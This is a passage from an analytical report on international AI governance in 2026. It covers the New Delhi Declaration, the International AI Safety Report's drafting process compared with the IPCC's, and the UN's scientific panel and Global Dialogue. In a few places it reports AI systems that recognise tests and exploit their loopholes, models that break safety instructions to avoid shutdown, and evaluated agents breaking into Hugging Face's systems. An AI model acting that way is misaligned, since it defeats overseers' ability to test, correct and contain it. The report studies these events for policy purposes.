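Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that participants had expected the declaration on a Friday, but it came out late on Saturday, 21 February, with both the United States and China among the endorsers. The first count was 88 countries and international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 states, the EU and the International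 Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The states include Britain, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

The text follows seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them the signatories "take note of" or "recognize" something that already exists or that others are preparing, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. The text mentions a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions, and guidance on retraining workers and on building resilient infrastructure.

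The New Delhi declaration covers security in one section of two paragraphs. In it, governments recognised the importance of secure AI, voluntary measures led by industry, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, tests and good practice that any country may use, and said it was important to better understand "potential security aspects". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

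A comparison with the Paris Statement suggests why the Trump administration could endorse the New Delhi text. The wording that reportedly put the administration off in Paris is gone. The New Delhi text contains none of the words "multilateral", "governance", "inclusive", "diversity" or "sustainable", and it does not name the United Nations. It refers instead to national sovereignty and national laws. Energy is still a theme, but as a question of efficiency and cost. India kept its main interest, wider access to AI for developing countries, and conceded on wording to get American support.

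Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier, when it refused to sign the Paris Statement. It said then that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the hard questions about national security. The New Delhi Declaration has less on both. Either the British government had lowered its standard for a summit text, or the reasons it gave in Paris were not the whole explanation. The most obvious change between the two summits was American participation, which gives some support to those who had doubted Downing Street's denial.

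Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The same was true of the Paris summit, where France announced more than €109 billion of investment and the European Commission promoted a programme of €200 billion. Investment is attractive to hosts because they can announce it at the summit without any other government's consent.

From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of states endorsing the main text more than tripled, while its content on the dangers of frontier AI shrank from several paragraphs to a phrase about security. Ho and colleagues had warned in 2023 that broad membership makes agreement harder, and the record is consistent with that. However, broader membership does not fully explain the change. The host of the Paris summit did not want thresholds, so the draft lacked them before any state had signed it, and the US administration had changed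 between Seoul and Paris. A small summit with the same French chair and agenda might have produced much the same text.

The Bletchley Declaration included a date for the governments' next meeting, and Britain confirmed the next hosts during the summit. The New Delhi Declaration names no host or date for another summit, and no unfinished work for one to take up. The promise that ministers made in Seoul on thresholds has no new deadline.

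## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, began at Bletchley and has continued under every summit host since. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded, describes it as inspired by the IPCC. The two drafting processes are similar, but the final stages are very different because the IPCC's member governments approve the wording of its reports.

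### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC's member governments control the beginning and the end of every report. Experts first draft an outline, and the governments decide whether to go ahead, what to cover, when to publish and how much to spend. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. The leaders of the relevant working group choose among the nominees, considering discipline, gender and region, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Hicks and Ward note that the authors and editors are volunteers.

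Any qualified expert may comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. The authors have to consider every comment before they write a second draft and a short Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments then comment on both. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with all the comments, and the IPCC eventually publishes the comments and the replies.

Governments then endorse the long chapters and the summary in different ways. They "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating the wording, according to a factsheet from the IPCC (2024). They "approve" the summary, which means delegates go through it line by line until they agree, while the authors make sure each change is consistent with the chapters.

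Kari De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes what happens to a disputed sentence in these sessions, which usually last a week. If a few delegations object, they meet the authors at the back of the hall or in a corridor to find other wording. If many object, the session's chair sends the sentence to a "contact group" led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The group may meet for days. Governments that still disagree can record their objection in a footnote or the minutes, or everyone can agree to delete the sentence.

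Governments find it hard to disown the summary after arguing over every line. Diplomats generally expect that nobody will question its findings in the UN climate negotiations, and campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits. De Pryck also found that most government comments make the text clearer. But a government can still distance itself from a summary it has approved. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then asked for the record to note that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

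Consensus also pushes the wording towards what the most reluctant government will accept. When delegates met over the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not reach the summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. The scientists also have some power. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on an earlier synthesis report, recalled that delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice until the authors threatened to resign. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

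Governments also set the timetable, so they can delay an already slow process. *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report* (Tandon and McSweeney, 2024) describes one failure to agree on when to publish the next set of reports. In October 2026, governments failed to agree for the sixth meeting in a row. Many governments want all three main reports published before a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the volumes on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

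The October meeting also left the IPCC without an agreed budget. Governments approved one for 2027 on 4 December, but they postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). An AI panel with the same rules would let any determined group of governments delay its findings, and in AI a one-year delay can make findings useless.

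### Who writes the Safety Report and who can change it

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned the report and chose Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited his team to summarising the best existing research on what frontier models can do and what risks they carry, without doing new research or recommending policies.

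The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) followed with detailed rules in February 2024. They give the chair most of the roles that governments have at the IPCC. He decides the scope, appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on the text, including its wording. The writers may cite only high-quality sources, but these need not be peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for that.

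Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at Bletchley could nominate one member, as could the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on the drafts. The chair seeks agreement among the members and decides when they can't reach it. Members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but no government can force the removal of a sentence.

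These rules covered only the first report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure for the second. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel then reviewed a full draft, as did a group of senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content.

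News releases often describe the Safety Report as "backed" by some 30 countries, which means that each country nominated an adviser. No government approves the text, and according to a disclaimer at the front, it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work. A minister can therefore ignore a finding without going back on anything the government has agreed to. That is much harder with an IPCC summary, which governments do approve.

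Britain has done much of the administrative work. In January 2025 the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later the secretariat had nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, and the British Crown owned the report's copyright. The arrangement has worked so far, but it leaves the project dependent on one government's goodwill.

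### What changed from one edition to the next

The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit and only six months after it was commissioned. It was the work of Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, a team of 75 experts that included an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The report covered what advanced AI could do, how well researchers could test it and make it safer, and the main kinds of risk, and it marked where experts agreed and disagreed.

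The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025 and involved 96 experts, by Mila's count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN in nominating advisers. The report covered biological and chemical attacks and the manipulation of public opinion. Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* noted that it also covered environmental damage, copyright and privacy.

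Within months, the report's team decided that one report a year was not enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained that the team would add shorter "Key Updates" when the evidence changed. AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* says the first update, in October 2025, warned that some models could tell when someone was testing them and changed their answers accordingly.

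The second update came in November and dealt with safeguards. It reported that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The Seoul summit had not assigned anyone to do this sort of count. Whether the frameworks worked in practice was uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

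The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers. The authors compared the state of AI with that of a year before:

- AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes. Models have since left that figure far behind.
- Evidence of misuse had grown. Security analyses by AI companies indicated that criminals and groups with links to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.
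- Tricking a model into giving harmful answers had become harder, but users could still sometimes manage it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.
- Testing models before release had become less reliable, because it was more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in it.

The use of AI in attacks is documented, although largely by the companies themselves. The finding on biological weapons is weaker, because the developers had only failed to rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to judge how far practical obstacles would stop someone with the right instructions.

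The report judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Events soon overtook this conclusion. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, examined the breach in September. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) argues that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

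The two assessments do not flatly contradict each other. People halted the breach, so it was not a loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, and the UN panel did not predict a severe loss of control. But a minister who read in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for one would have had little warning of the breach a few months later.

### The United States drops out

The United States is not listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, although its Department of Commerce had put its name to the 2025 edition. Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back the final version, and said it had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why.

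The United States may have refused because it objected to the content, or as part of a wider retreat from international agreements and bodies. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The refusal is also consistent with the administration's conduct at the Paris summit a year earlier, though that doesn't prove its motive. Bengio said only that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

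The United States' withdrawal had little practical effect. Writers from Harvard, Stanford and MIT worked on the report, the largest American AI companies reviewed it, and it came out on time. A withdrawal would have done more damage at the IPCC, where one large government can block a sentence or help to stall a timetable. The Safety Report's independence from governments protected it, but also made leaving easy, because the United States had never approved any of the text and so had nothing to repudiate. China's nominee stayed on the panel, so the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is now outside a process that its main rival supports.

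### How the authors handle disagreement

The rules require the report to state where experts agree and to explain why they disagree elsewhere. On jobs, for instance, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others think widespread automation could considerably reduce employment and wages. The evidence they cited so far showed no effect on total employment, but some decline in demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. On the speed of progress, they similarly presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

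The team includes people who publicly disagree about AI. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who expects AI to develop more like an ordinary technology. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group. National nominees can also dissent by name, as the Irish representative did in the interim edition, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative".

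### Criticism of the report

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford, called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks. It also found several faults in the report. Most of the few dozen countries involved were rich. Britain had written the rules alone and given one person full editorial control. The report left out systems that were already affecting people's lives, such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, and it focused on risks when many governments cared as much or more about benefits. The process had no way to use confidential company data or secret government information, or to take in the public's views.

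The chair's power is a serious weakness in the report's rules. Bengio picks the writers and settles their disputes, and he has argued for years that AI could endanger humanity, so anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has reason to be wary. The report's text gives less reason for suspicion than its rules do. A chair bent on raising the alarm would hardly have published the finding that current systems were incapable of escaping control, and he would probably not have recruited Narayanan and Kapoor. Still, readers have to rely on Bengio's fairness, and the rules would give a less fair successor the same freedom.

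The 2026 edition moved further from what critics wanted on scope. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the earlier treatment of bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues said they wanted to complement the UN panel rather than compete with it. Poorer countries may find less in this edition that concerns them. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

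Pouget and colleagues had in fact recommended a division of labour much like this one. They thought no single body could be fast, rigorous and representative at once. Their solution was a broad UN report, written with governments over several years in the manner of the IPCC, alongside a yearly report by independent scientists on advanced AI alone. For the yearly report they considered three permanent hosts:

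- the network of national AI institutes, a natural successor to the British team but one with an uncertain future;
- the OECD, which had done similar work well but has a restricted membership;
- the International Science Council, which brings less political baggage and has weaker funding.

None of the three had taken over the report by the 2026 edition, and its formal mandate still came from the 2023 Bletchley summit. That mandate was initially for one year. The British government and Bengio have kept the work going since then, though no treaty or UN resolution obliges anyone to continue it.

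### Signs of influence

The governments at Bletchley wanted the report to inform national and international policy, but the summit texts show little sign of this. The computer scientist Alistair Knott observed in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that the Paris Statement did not mention the first full edition, which had come out less than two weeks before the summit. At a workshop of national AI institutes held around the time of the summit, speakers called the summit a wasted opportunity and said it should have given the report more attention.

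The Indian government's conduct a year later is more telling. Vaishnaw's foreword praised thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a specific safeguard if its model reaches a specific level of danger. Eighteen days after the report came out, his government's summit ended with a declaration that didn't include the words "safety" or "risk".

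The report's influence on laws and company rules is harder to trace. It makes no recommendations for legislators to copy, and regulators who learn from it need not say so. The 2026 edition records the spread of company safety frameworks and the first moves in a few jurisdictions to make some of these practices legal requirements, but this does not show that the report caused either development. Many of the companies had promised frameworks at Seoul, before the first full edition was published.

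According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a notice listing the advisory panel's members, the nominees are supposed to share and promote the findings at home. Australia's place still had no nominee in July 2025.

### Compared with the plan for IPAIS

Against the seven design principles that Suleyman, Amodei and their co-authors set for IPAIS, the Safety Report compares as follows:

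| IPAIS principle | What the Safety Report has achieved | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from around the world | Nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya and Brazil | The US government; most poor countries |
| Led by science | Independent writers with full discretion | Agreed limits on the chair's power |
| Focus on safety and security | Yes, and more strictly since 2026 | |
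| Companies trust it with detailed information | The leading companies review drafts | Any channel for confidential data |
| No regulatory or policymaking power | None, and no policy recommendations | |
| Internationally recognised benchmarks | A summary of tests that others have made | Benchmarks of its own |
| Stable, independent funding | British support since 2023 | A permanent home and a budget that no single government controls |

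Suleyman and colleagues also wanted estimates of when AI would reach particular milestones, and the 2026 edition begins to provide these with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The larger gap is that the Safety Report relies on published sources, so it can cover a dangerous capability only after the developer, or an outside tester with access, has chosen to write about it.

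## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2025 the United Nations created its own scientific panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The UN Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. The United Nations also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting at which governments hear and discuss the UN Panel's findings.

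### Why the advisory body did not propose an agency

When Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, he asked it to consider what a new international agency for AI might do, what form it might take and how soon. Ian Bremmer, who with Suleyman had proposed an emergency board that August, was one of its two rapporteurs. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024, after 18 specialist consultations with more than 500 experts.

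The members wrote that they did "not currently recommend" an agency. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. The second reason probably mattered more, since they also wrote that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

The advisory body also found the comparison with the IAEA weak. The agency was founded on a bargain in which states got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they would not build nuclear weapons. Those weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and states control much of the material. The advisory body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and it noted that companies hold many of the most powerful systems.

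The members said governments might later need an agency if developers were close to building systems that nobody could control or contain, if somebody deployed systems that no one could trace back to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

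The advisory body's members recognised that a response that begins only when a threat appears might come too late, because AI systems are fast and opaque. They therefore proposed that a scientific panel and a policy dialogue monitor for threats. But warnings are useful only if somebody has agreed to act on them, and the advisory body left that decision entirely to member states. The UN Panel's analysis of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 is the kind of evidence this monitoring is meant to provide, but no rule obliges governments to respond to it.

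The advisory body recommended seven measures instead of an agency: the panel, the dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for sharing training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It suggested risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an early topic for the dialogue, through which the UN would have taken up the work that 27 ministers had promised in Seoul four months earlier.

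### What governments agreed to

Governments took up the first two recommendations almost at once. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In its AI passages, reproduced by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, as *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments committed themselves to a panel and a dialogue. They asked the Secretary-General only for options for voluntary funding and a proposal for an office, which became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

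Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution is more modest than the advisory body's plan in several ways.

| | Advisory body, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's main report | Annual, on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Annual, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
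| Shorter papers | Quarterly digests on AI for development, and reports on emerging risks | Thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | States share them voluntarily at the dialogue | No provision |
| Staff and money | A new AI office | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations |

"Non-prescriptive" means the panel may tell governments what the evidence shows about a policy but may not tell them to adopt it. The IPCC works under a similar rule. The resolution has no separate clause forbidding recommendations, so the limit depends on that one word, and the panel's members have to judge when describing the evidence becomes giving advice.

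Like the Compact before it, the resolution excludes military AI. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The final text is stricter, stating that the activities of both the panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain". The exclusion removed a subject the major powers would have fought hardest over, and it probably helped the resolution pass without a vote. It also leaves a large gap, because an army and a bank can use the same general-purpose model to look for flaws in software, but the panel may study only the bank's use of it.

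The Assembly also did not give the panel any right to information. Its task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish, as the Safety Report does and IPAIS would have.

The panel and the Dialogue may also be short-lived. Governments will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and under the resolution they may then decide whether to continue both. The first panel members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change the panel's mandate or let it lapse before those terms end.

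### Forty members and a recorded vote

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General publishes criteria for panel members and invites applications from anyone. He gives "due consideration" to government nominees, but no government has a right to a seat. He then recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them.

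Guterres said more than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Three UN bodies reviewed them: UNESCO, ODET and the telecommunications agency. The 40 he recommended come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

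The members serve in their personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

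The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press also quoted her as saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "non-transparent way".

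The first objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process leads than as a criticism of the resolution itself. The panel can't prescribe policy and the two-day discussion can't regulate anyone, so governments would cede no authority to either. But the advisory body had said that AI might one day need an agency with enforcement powers, and a government that doesn't want such an agency has a reason to oppose the first steps toward one.

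The complaint about selection has more merit. The criteria and the call were public, but the Assembly received the 40 names as a single list that it could only accept or reject as a whole. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said he has links with state institutions, including a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank. But Mexico's representative praised the care taken in the selection. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

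The timing is odd because the same American administration had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote in August, and the panel's powers did not change between then and February. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, American delegates forced a vote the same day on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. They did not force a vote on the panel.

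The vote had no direct effect on the panel's work. Both American members, the data scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, took their seats, since neither represents the government. The vote is more likely to reduce the panel's funding and the attention it receives. The panel relies partly on donations, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has said publicly that it considers the panel illegitimate.

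### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, it published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, supported the work. The report represents a broad consensus, but no member has to agree with every point.

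The panel's report covers seven domains: AI science, health and education, the economy, security and the environment, human rights, child safety, and governance. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI. In a press release (United Nations, 2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, calls the findings "independently verified". That goes too far, because the members reviewed other people's research and ran no tests of their own. Gill's office coordinates the panel's secretariat.

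To illustrate the pace of progress, the panel cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI. The best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, when Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, it reported that the model scored 74% with the use of tools.

Control over the technology is concentrated. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models that year. A few firms therefore make most of the decisions about which safeguards to use and when a model is safe enough to release.

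The panel's central warning is that AI's capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Its argument runs as follows:

- Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they design most of the safety tests. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.
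- Tests wear out. A model may have memorised the published answers, or the best models may all score so highly that a test can no longer rank them.
- Besides recognising tests, as the Safety Report had already noted, some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid a shutdown. A model that does both could hide a dangerous ability from its examiners.
- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to test than chatbots, and several agents working together can go wrong in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal.

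The members concluded that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The first two steps of the argument are well supported. The third relies partly on experiments in which researchers set up the situation, which are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

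The panel's most vivid example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In spring 2026 an early version found a fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that reviewers had missed for 27 years. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when it had the help of advanced models. Defenders gained a great deal from this, but an attacker with the same model could have used the flaws. Anthropic decided who would get access, and the panel relied largely on what Anthropic and Mozilla had published, an example of the dependence on developers that the panel itself complained about.

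Much of the document covers benefits, as well as harms that have little to do with frontier AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, with good results because clinics were ready to treat those who needed it. In Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "antibiotics" as "insecticides". In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutoring program that gave hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm.

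The evidence on jobs conflicts. One study found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome. They may, but the American figure covers only one age group, so national institutions may not fully explain the difference.

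There are also signs of haste. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States. The error does not change any conclusion, but a scientific body that hopes governments will rely on its summary needs to catch such errors.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

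The panel emphasized what it called an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to regulate well, but by the time researchers have studied one generation of models, companies have put the next into use. A government that waits for clear evidence may also act too late, because some decisions cannot be undone. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them.

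This is a strong argument against treating a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, but it is much less helpful in deciding what to do. Taken alone, it would justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, and premature rules have drawbacks too, as Vance had argued in Paris. The panel did not say how much evidence each measure should require, and its mandate would have made that difficult.

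Its members proposed narrowing the dilemma by gathering evidence sooner. They described tests of models working in realistic environments, methods for examining what happens inside a model, monitoring after release, and public databases of incidents. They called the problem "serious but not insurmountable". Most of these measures require access that only the developers can give.

In places the panel came close to giving advice, although it is not allowed to prescribe policy. Its members wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also called for sustained discussion among developers, states and scientists, and described a platform at the UN as "one promising option" for hosting it. The wording was careful, but the panel was supporting a larger role for its own parent organisation, which is what the United States had said it feared.

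The panel could not say whether time saved on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies, or what will happen to employment. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the real extent of the danger remains "poorly understood". It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but had little evidence on which of them work. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Before then, it planned to publish thematic briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance.

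### The Dialogue in Geneva

Governments discussed the preliminary report five days after it came out, at the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and more than 30 of the panel's 40 members were due to attend. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, which the UN held alongside an existing technology summit to save money and travel.

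The only formal product was a summary by the two chairs. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest of that summary, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
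3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring them together.

A chairs' summary is a much weaker document than a declaration. Diplomats negotiated the wording of the summit declarations, and each government then decided whether to sign. In Geneva the chairs wrote down what they had heard. No delegation had to agree to the text, so none can later be accused of breaking a commitment. The fourth area shows how loosely "convergence" can be used. In February the American delegation had told the Assembly that the UN should not dictate AI governance, and it would have been unlikely to sign a text praising the UN's role in it.

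The method has advantages. No government can hold up a summary, as a few have done with the IPCC's timetable, and delegates may speak more freely when they aren't defending a text. But the digest of the four areas leaves out most of the panel's central warning. It doesn't mention loss of control, catastrophic misuse or the failure of safety tests, and it presents risk mainly as something to balance against opportunity.

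The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*, a notice on a research blog. It will be harder for governments because they will negotiate over substance for the first time in this process. The Dialogue's chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Compact, which may also decide whether the process continues.

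### Is universal membership worth the price?

Civil society groups had doubts early on. In June 2025, *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, by the online human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would deliver the transparent, effective and human rights-based approach that governments had promised. The organisation wanted the negotiations put "back on track".

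The final resolution addressed part of this criticism. Human rights are among the Dialogue's listed subjects, and companies and civil society take part in its plenary. The 2027 consultations, however, are for governments, and the chairs need only take other contributions "into account". Groups from poor countries may also struggle to attend, since help with travel depends on voluntary donations.

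A more basic criticism is that countries make no decisions at the Dialogue. Its defenders reply that including every country is itself the achievement. The advisory body had examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but none from the group that contains Western Europe and North America.

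The figure of 118 countries is less meaningful now that ninety states have endorsed the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, though the panel was still citing it that July. But the argument does not depend on the exact count. People in those countries use AI systems built elsewhere, often in languages the systems handle badly, and their governments have few experts who could assess a frontier model. A report by scientists from 37 countries gives those governments something to rely on besides the assurances of the companies selling to them. The panel also looked at the Tigrinya language, which a panel from a dozen rich countries might not have done.

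Universal membership gives the Dialogue a good claim to speak for the people AI affects, but very little influence over the people who build it. Developing countries, which form a large majority in the Assembly, have consistently asked for help with skills, infrastructure and access, and China's representative wanted the panel to make such help a "core issue". These demands are reasonable, but they draw attention away from the small number of companies whose models could do the most damage. The two states where those companies are based also disagree about whether the UN should be involved.

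### The UN Panel beside the Safety Report

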